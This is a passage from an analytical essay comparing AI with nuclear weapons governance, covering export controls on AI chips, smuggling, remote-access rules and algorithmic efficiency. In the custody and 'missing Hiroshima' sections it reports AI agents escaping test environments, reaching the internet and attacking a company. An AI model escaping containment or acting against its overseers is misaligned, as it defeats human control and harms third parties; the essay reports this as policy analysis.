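Horowitz and Kahn make the most direct argument against the analogy. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. Such export controls work only if the cartel's members control an input that nobody else can get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such input.

They accept that compute comes closest. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates their production, relying on machines from ASML of the Netherlands. But smugglers have reportedly moved Nvidia's chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own, especially since controls give them a reason to. Better algorithms may also reduce the number of chips needed for the same work.

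Horowitz and Kahn overstate the contrast with uranium when they write that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Many countries have uranium deposits, but highly enriched uranium and plutonium have to be manufactured. Suppliers withheld the machines and knowledge for making them, which created a manufacturing bottleneck much like the one in chips. The withheld technology also spread despite the controls, as Khan's sales showed, and by June 2025 Iran had an estimated 20,000 centrifuges or more.

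The strongest argument for the analogy is that AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on an input that governments can control. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likens AI training to uranium enrichment because each needs an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says both inputs are dual-use, expensive to make and countable, and have concentrated supply chains. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose tracking chips to keep them with legitimate users, much as export controls limit fissile material. They would also protect model weights and research, which implies that controlling chips isn't enough. Even Klyman and Piliero, who reject the analogy overall, say governments can control compute, and that the United States and China account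 for more than two-thirds of the world's supply.

The objection about algorithms is harder to answer. Thermodynamics determines how much separative work it takes to enrich a kilogram of uranium for a bomb, whatever machine is used. Designers can use less material per bomb, but only up to a point. Lincy and Milhollin assume 16 kilograms in a finished core and cite experts who think Iran could manage with seven, at a lower yield. There is no known minimum for the computation needed to reach a given AI capability, and researchers keep reducing the amount required. If a rule covers only projects above a fixed amount of compute, the models it misses will therefore become more capable each year.

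Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls only give a country time before its competitors catch up. That is probably right, but nuclear export controls also mostly gave countries time, and that time was often useful.

They also argue that if free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, withholding the best chips does little to change how people use AI. This is convincing for uses that existing models support, but less so for a capability that no model yet has, because that will probably appear first in a system that only a few companies can afford to train.

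### Is there a line between peaceful and military use?

The bargain in the NPT assumes that a country can have nuclear power without having the bomb. Klyman and Piliero see a clear line between the two, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep their programs peaceful by supplying reactor fuel in return for a promise not to enrich uranium. AI has no such line between peaceful and harmful uses, because a model that helps chemists make a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

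They are right about AI but make the line between civilian and military nuclear technology sound firmer than it is. By Holdren's figures, enriching uranium to 5 percent for a power station takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach the 93 percent used in weapons. About 2,900 modern centrifuges can fuel one large reactor, and the same machines could enrich enough uranium for 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design.

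Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a government has enriched its uranium, and a government that reaches 60 percent, as Iran did, is expected to explain why. No measurement of an AI model's weights separates peaceful models from dangerous ones. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a network, but defenders want that ability too.

AI also has far broader civilian uses than nuclear technology, so a country would lose more by giving it up. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Sweden could renounce the bomb without giving up anything its factories used, while a country that renounced advanced AI would lose something in almost every industry.

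So they would rather regulate AI through bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used products. This approach suits an AI system that reads X-rays or helps fly an aircraft, but it suits a general model less well, because the same model can cause harm in several sectors and some of the danger may arise while its developer is still testing it.

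Their argument about weapons of mass destruction is weaker. They say that AI is one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire, like having more physics PhDs, and that governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. The comparison fails because AI is easy to copy, as they stress elsewhere in the same essay, while a physicist takes years to train and can work in only one place at a time.

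*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of expert papers from Perry World House, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. The cartel's members would in effect have to agree on that distinction themselves, because the technology doesn't separate the two.

### Does the advantage come all at once?

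Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even one old, crude bomb changes how other governments treat a state. They see AI as more like electricity or the combustion engine, where the advantage depends on how good the technology is and how well a country uses it.

The NPT divides countries by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon, which is a yes-or-no question. A treaty on AI would have to choose a level of capability, and a country just below that level would be almost as strong as one just above it. Klyman and Piliero add that AI's advantages don't plateau. Once a state can destroy its enemy, more warheads add little, which made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to accept limits. If a lead in AI keeps bringing advantages, the leading country has less reason to stop.

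The main reply concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, such a system might overcome a rival's cyber defences and disable its military command. The essay quotes a report in which the sole owner could be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could make the value of AI binary, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

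For that to happen, the first system would have to be much better than its competitors, and its owner would have to turn the lead into power before a rival a few months behind caught up. The Modern War Institute essay gives a reason for doubt, drawn from the scholar Jeffrey Ding. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, and a country's ability to absorb such a technology often mattered more than inventing it. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is another reason for doubt, because it did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow, which tightened its hold on eastern Europe and built its own bomb. Defenders can answer that the early American arsenal was small and that a superintelligence could sabotage a rival's programme directly, but the second point is a prediction about a system nobody has built.

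If they are right, the nuclear analogy will fit better as AI improves, and the race would become more dangerous because coming second would be much worse than it is now. The Perry World House papers consider another possibility, that very advanced AI would mainly make destructive capabilities more widely available. Agreements between great powers are a natural response to a decisive advantage for one of them, but would do much less about thousands of people with the means to do serious harm.

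### Who owns it, and who guards it?

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still guard them, whereas firms build most AI. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay in War on the Rocks, that the important difference is custody. The Pentagon uses "surety" to mean its duty to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody steals one or launches one by accident. AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting their products to as many people as possible. Gibbons credits them with some precautions. For example, Anthropic at first shared Mythos 5 only with trusted organisations that could use it to fix security flaws. She argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same surety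 as warheads, but she doubts this is possible.

Her contrast fits open-weight models best. But a company that sells access over the internet can have hundreds of millions of users and still hold the only copies of its weights. Users can misuse the model, but the company can refuse their requests or close their accounts. A weapons supplier has no similar way to block the use of a weapon it has handed over.

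Custody is harder for AI in one way that physical security can't fix, because an AI system, unlike a warhead, can try to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, got out of a closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

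A legislature can change who owns a technology, but not what it costs to copy. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the only lawful owner of fissile material, and Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964. Government ownership was relatively easy to establish in 1946 because the government had paid for the whole industry. To do the same with AI, it would have to take control of companies with private investors and customers around the world, and it could not do this to firms in China.

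### What can outsiders detect?

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive debris on paper filters, and Washington knew of the test within weeks. According to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials still refused to believe it until they saw other intelligence. The first superintelligence would leave no such debris, so a rival might not know that a developer had built one, and the developer itself might take some time to recognise it.

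AI data centres may be easier to detect than uranium enrichment plants. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges would fit into about 32,000 square feet, twice a professional hockey rink's ice surface, and could enrich enough uranium for a weapon in four months. Iran built its Fordow plant, designed for about that many centrifuges, in secret until it was exposed in 2009. Such a plant's electricity use would not necessarily reveal it either. By Holdren's figures, the 2,900 modern centrifuges that supply a large reactor draw only about two megawatts. By contrast, Belfield's example of a data centre that outsiders could detect and monitor is a 960-megawatt Amazon campus.

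A government would find it harder to hide a very large training run than an enrichment plant, unless it could split the work among many small sites. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside a data centre are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Chips also emit no radiation for border guards to detect, though this difference matters less because smugglers can shield highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have much more to examine while a developer is training a large model than afterwards, when the model is a file.

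### Can rules keep up?

Nuclear rules rely on quantities that barely change. Making a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium takes the same separative work today as it did in 1968, when the NPT opened for signature. Nuclear technology moved quickly at first. The first bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and the first hydrogen bomb about seven years after that. But by 1968 the basic designs had settled, and diplomats knew what they were regulating.

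AI is still changing quickly, and Kluth uses game theory to explain why this matters in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg column from September 2026. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to betray the other. They can learn to cooperate if they play repeatedly, which is roughly how he thinks the Cold War became stable. He doubts that AI rivals will get that chance, because the technology has changed so much within a few months. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline.

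Hatz found that recent work compares AI with later stages of nuclear history than earlier work did. She suggests that the best analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

Any control with a fixed threshold has this problem, whether the threshold is a chip's speed or the compute used in training. The Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its lists after the discoveries in Iraq, but AI regulators would have to make such changes every year or so. Someone would therefore need the authority to make them without negotiating a new treaty.

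### The missing Hiroshima

All these controls need political support, which the bombing of Hiroshima helped to create. A single bomb destroyed a city and killed tens of thousands of people in a day, and afterwards the danger was hard to deny.

AI has had no such event. According to the September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, in Minval Politika's translation, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that advanced models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, which alarmed Washington. The article concludes that these incidents are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight requires, because they are remote from most people's lives, their meaning is disputed, and they have not yet caused large-scale damage.

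Even people close to AI disagree about how dangerous it is. In August, Garton Ash reported from Silicon Valley that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had an intuition that "we're toast" (*Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, 2026). Elon Musk was predicting an age of abundance, but also a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would murder everyone.

An AI disaster would not necessarily lead governments to agree on controls. Hiroshima convinced people that the bomb was terrible, but they did not agree on what to do about it. Within two weeks Stalin had set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible, and the Baruch Plan failed soon afterwards. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the bombing, when the Cuban missile crisis and fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had frightened people again. An AI disaster could likewise lead to a race,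 particularly if it showed governments how powerful the technology was.

AI may also never cause a single disaster like Hiroshima, in which case governments that wait for one will act too late. CISAC's essay compares AI to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. On this view, the harm from AI spreads through society in uncertain and complicated ways, as disinformation, polarisation and fake media erode people's trust in what they see.

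People also took nuclear winter seriously without having seen it. Scientists published the theory in 1983, based on computer models, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said it had influenced him, although researchers still disagree about how severe the effect would be. But the scientists' audience already knew what nuclear weapons could do to a city, while people who warn about AI have no equivalent to point to. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that society could suffer both gradual damage and a sudden catastrophe.

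The table takes each property in the form on which nuclear controls rely.

| Property of nuclear weapons | Control that relies on it | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Making one takes equipment that few can supply | Export controls | Holds for the most advanced models, while chip-making stays concentrated |
| Each new weapon needs as much material as the last | Limits on transfer; disarmament | Fails for the weights; holds in part for running many copies |
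| Measurements can separate peaceful from military use | The NPT bargain; safeguards | Fails |
| The strategic advantage comes all at once | A treaty line between those who have it and those who don't | Fails today; might hold for superintelligence |
| States own and guard it | Military custody | Fails, though law could change ownership |
| Outsiders can detect production or testing | Inspection and monitoring | Holds in part: large data centres are visible, but their work and the copied files are not |
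| The technology changes slowly | Fixed lists and thresholds | Fails |
| Nearly everyone accepts that the danger is real | Political support for every other control | Holds in part: many experts and leaders warn of it, but no event has settled the dispute |

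## How well do export controls on AI chips work?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. No other government policy on an ingredient of AI is as close to the way governments control nuclear material. The US government has often changed which chips it restricts and who can buy them, so it is hard to judge how well consistent restrictions would work.

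### Chips as the uranium of AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling chips. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it almost for free. A chip is a physical object that can do a limited amount of work at once, so its owner can refuse to sell it or rent it out. Officials can also count chips and rate their speed, and very few companies can supply them. Each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The controls can also be narrow, because high-end AI chips for data centres were, by the paper's estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022.

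Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, with chips in the place of the uranium. They admit that the comparison is inexact, because uranium is the material being processed, while a chip does the processing. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

A smuggled chip can train one model after another for years, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. Export controls on chips are therefore more like suppliers' restrictions on centrifuge technology than like the accounting of fissile material. The centrifuge restrictions delayed Pakistan and Iran but did not stop them.

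The paper concedes that AI has many uses and that published weights are easy to copy. It also concedes that better algorithms and hardware will erode export controls, which therefore mostly determine when a capability spreads and to whom.

### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

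TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the bureau multiplies speed by the length of the numbers to put fast, rough arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale. It uses whichever length gives the highest score. Nvidia's H100, used for many of the AI models of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to comply with the export rules.

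| Chip | Calculation | TPP | TPP per square millimetre | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 × 16 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 990 × 16 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster. Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while running a finished model often depends on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone therefore lets through a chip that is poor for training but good for running finished models for customers.

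### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on its measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold China the H800, essentially an H100 with connections slow enough to fall outside the rule. DeepSeek legally used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added limits on TPP per square millimetre, to catch small chips that a buyer could combine. The H20 was just under the new limits, with a score 32 points below the lowest tier of 2,400. The revision also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to companies abroad that are headquartered in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

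The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. Close allies would have been largely exempt, while most other countries would have faced national caps equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each over three years, with some exceptions. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It did not replace the rule for 18 months.

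Policy on sales to China changed direction several times in the same period. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, this time because of its memory and connection speeds, and in July it said it would grant them. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The fee raises a separate legal question about whether a government may sell licences for a share of revenue.

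The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for such chips, but they now consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily and AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, at about 20,900, but Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, does not. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders. It may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

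The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The theory is that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia will be slower to build an industry of their own.

The reviews seem to have been less careful than the rule's text suggests. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* reports that The New York Times visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were meant for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military, although some of them were not on the list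 when officials approved their licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. Deliveries were much smaller, and the licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips. The company has since halted all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved.

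If all 880,000 chips had arrived and worked together at 400 trillion operations per second each, they could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. No real cluster is that large or that well connected. The figure still shows how much the controls depend on licensing, because a government can approve more chips in six months than smugglers are likely to move in a year.

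The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

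The Commerce Department issued its remote access rule without prior notice or comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The press release from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally describe their own rules this way, and the law firm WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

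### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the researchers had to infer a total from scattered reports.

Most later evidence of chip smuggling is reported in dollars. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In December the Justice Department announced a case over $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, much of it servers containing Nvidia chips.

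The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. 정 (2026), in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, summarises a Financial Times investigation of its network. In March 2023 the US government put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its trade blacklist but not Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, which could still buy from Nvidia. Megaspeed had grown out of the foreign arm of a Chinese games company. Its Malaysian affiliate bought servers from Aivres, and declared imports worth $4.6 billion in the year from December 2024. People familiar with the trade said a large share of the chips went on to China, where they sold for several times the normal price. American officials who visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 found powerful chips still in their boxes.

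At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion buys about 115,000 chips. If most of them reached China, this one network moved nearly as many chips in a year as the think tank's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. That would suggest the true total is in the upper part of the think tank's range, but the price is a rough assumption and some of the machines may have stayed in Malaysia.

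Nvidia long denied that chip smuggling was a problem. When The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and carried into China, Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched", as China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) recounts. A year later, Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia until the Megaspeed scandal, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

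Location checks could improve enforcement. Nvidia offers customers optional software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks compulsory, and Nvidia has opposed it. According to Reuters, Congress might attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act in December. Location checks would make it harder to resell chips secretly, but would not stop a customer from using a chip remotely from another country.

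### Renting chips abroad

For three years, Chinese companies could rent the best chips even though they could not buy them. The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" based in China but left unclear whether that included computing delivered over the internet. As Chinese purchases fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An investor quoted by China Money Network said that chips could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". In summer 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

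Chinese AI models also contain what researchers consider fingerprints of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such evidence can suggest which chips a developer used, but it can't easily show whether the developer smuggled them into China or rented them elsewhere.

The November rule limits rented computing to a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,840 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is strict for now, if the government can enforce it. A company might try to avoid the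 limit by renting just under 750 chips at each of several sites through different subsidiaries, but a single training run across those sites would need links between them, and the rule counts linked sites together.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not covered, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that the bureau also lobbied for a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals. If a court rejected this reading, the rentals could resume.

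### Stockpiles and Chinese chips

Buyers who expect a ban can stockpile chips before it takes effect. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls in 2022. In August 2023, two months before the second set of rules, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. A stockpile loses value as chips improve, so it postpones the effect of a control by a few years at most. But stockpiles would have made the effect of the 2022 rule hard to see in 2023 or 2024 even if nobody had smuggled anything.

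Making its own chips is a more lasting way for China to get around the controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C scores about 12,500 by outside estimates, roughly four-fifths of an H100's score. But Chinese factories struggle to make enough of them, because without ASML's most advanced machines they use older ones that take more steps and waste more chips, and they are short of the fast memory that AI chips need. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei also had a stock of processor dies, because an intermediary had obtained some two million for it from TSMC in Taiwan despite the controls.

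Output has probably grown since then, although outsiders have little reliable information about it. The Straits Times reports that Chinese chips still need more power and cost more to do the same work. Poe Zhao, who follows the industry, told AFP that Nvidia's chips make it faster and easier to do the best work but "are no longer the only path".

Huang argued for years that export controls create this competition. Sastry and colleagues also expected that refusing to sell chips would give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. The argument has some merit, because a Chinese developer with no access to Nvidia has to buy from Huawei. But Beijing was spending heavily on chip-making well before 2022, and it did not stop when Washington offered the H200. Days after Trump's announcement in December 2025, White House adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the chip (Roy,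 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If Beijing limits purchases of foreign chips to protect its own industry, selling more of them will do little to keep China dependent.

### Better algorithms

Developers also get round a shortage of chips by needing fewer. Suppose that the computation required for a given level of performance falls to a third each year. A run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

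10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

operations in three years. The 750 rented H100s that would have needed more than ten years for the original run could then finish an equivalent one in under five months.

Tripling is close to the best-known estimate, which is rather uncertain. In 2024 researchers working with Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that range means the compute needed falls by a factor of between about 6 and nearly 150.

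DeepSeek's V3 offers a rough check on whether training efficiency triples each year. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per token for each parameter in use. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and outperformed the original version on most tests with about a sixth of the computation. If efficiency had tripled each year, matching GPT-4 would have taken about a seventh. One pair of models is weak evidence, and a developer can look more efficient than it is by training on the answers of stronger models, as the US government accuses Chinese laboratories of doing.

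This is a problem for any threshold written into law. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to cut such a threshold to a third of its previous level every year, and each cut would extend the rule to smaller companies and to more work that is harmless.

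The leaders can use better algorithms too. Sastry and colleagues point out that the computation needed for any fixed ability falls while the computation needed for the very best model rises. A country with fewer chips can therefore match last year's best models and still be unable to match this year's. That lag may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but not for one that wants to keep every hostile actor from having a model able to help design a pathogen, because the rival will eventually have one.

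### Shortages, and a short gap

Chinese developers have complained for years about access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its being trained with less computation than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then in charge of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research.

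Such statements may be partly excuses, but what companies try to buy is also evidence that they lack computing power. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips under the new licensing policy and got approval for 75,000. It would probably not have applied for so many if it already had enough computing power. Buyers on the black market also pay several times the normal price, which they would not do if they could get equivalent chips at home.

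Yet Chinese models are close to the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Since that estimate, releases from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have put more pressure on American companies.

The short gap between American and Chinese models, which critics take as proof that the controls failed, has at least two other explanations. Chinese developers had stockpiles, smuggled chips and, until November 2026, an apparently legal way to rent the best hardware, so for much of this time the controls restricted them less than the rules imply. And a gap in test scores doesn't measure how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, which is where Lin felt the shortage. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without any controls. Chinese models might have been level with American ones, or ahead.

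If supporters blame every disappointing result on poor enforcement, no result can count against the policy. The November rule is a better test than any earlier control because it closes the largest legal loophole. If it survives in court, officials enforce it, and Chinese models are still only about seven months behind in 2028, it will be hard to argue that access to American chips matters very much.

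### What CoCom and Wassenaar show

During the Cold War, the Western allies ran a joint embargo on strategic goods through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in 1950 and had 17 members by the end. It had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists of restricted goods under its own law. Every member had to consent to changes to the lists and to exceptions for particular sales to the Soviet bloc.

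Exceptions to the embargo required unanimity, which made it stricter because the United States alone could block a sale by an ally. Additions to the lists also had to be unanimous, which weakened the embargo when a new technology appeared, since any member whose companies hoped to sell it could keep it off. Western Europe traded more with the East than the United States did, and it repeatedly pressed for shorter lists and won large cuts in the 1950s.

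Companies also cheated. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for shaping submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, and described them on the export papers as a simpler model. The sale came to light only years later. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, although other analysts believe the submarines were already becoming quieter. The method, which would have been familiar to Megaspeed's suppliers, relied on honest-looking paperwork and a government with little reason to look closely at a good export order.

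CoCom, under which the United States could block other members' sales to Moscow, closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is weaker by design. Its 42 members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. The lists change only by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. Western governments have complained that it has done so since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States and several partners began adopting matching controls on advanced chip-making and quantum computers outside the arrangement.

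The chip controls don't require unanimous agreement because the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which in practice covers nearly all advanced chips. TSMC must obey the rules even though Taiwan never voted on them. Washington still needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict chip-making machines, and secured this in 2023 through negotiation and pressure. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion likewise risk import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

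By acting alone, the United States avoids its allies' vetoes but not commercial interests, which are now strongest in the United States itself. Nvidia lobbied to sell the H200, and the US government approved the sales and takes a share of the revenue. Under CoCom, the US government usually argued for refusing sales.

### How much time?

The efficiency arithmetic gives a rough idea of the delay that a chip control can cause. Suppose that one country has a tenth of another's compute for its largest training runs, and that both become three times as efficient every year. The weaker country will reach the stronger one's present level when its efficiency has improved tenfold, which takes

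ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

If it also doubles its stock of chips each year, its effective compute grows sixfold annually and the delay falls to about 15 months. Copying published methods or rival models' answers would shorten the delay further.

A delay of one or two years would be useful if a model could find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, because defenders with earlier access could repair much of that software first. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the time to build defences before the capability spreads. The delay is worth much less if the leading country uses it only to build a stronger model, because it will then face the same problem with a more capable model. Meanwhile, China is using the time to make chips.

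Keeping advanced AI chips from China permanently would take much more. China would have to remain unable to make chips that Taiwan already makes, and the amount of computation needed for a dangerous capability would have to stop falling. American governments would also have to keep refusing very profitable sales for decades, and since 2022 they have not managed to do so for four years.

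## Can an AI model be controlled once it has been trained?

Chip controls slow the training of new models, but an existing model's abilities can spread without any chips crossing a border. The developer can publish the weights, a thief can copy them, or a competitor can train its own model on the first model's answers. The United States has tried before to control information the way it controls goods, first for nuclear weapons and later for encryption, with quite different results.

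### Open release

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell it, and Moonshot AI followed in July with Kimi K3. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models.

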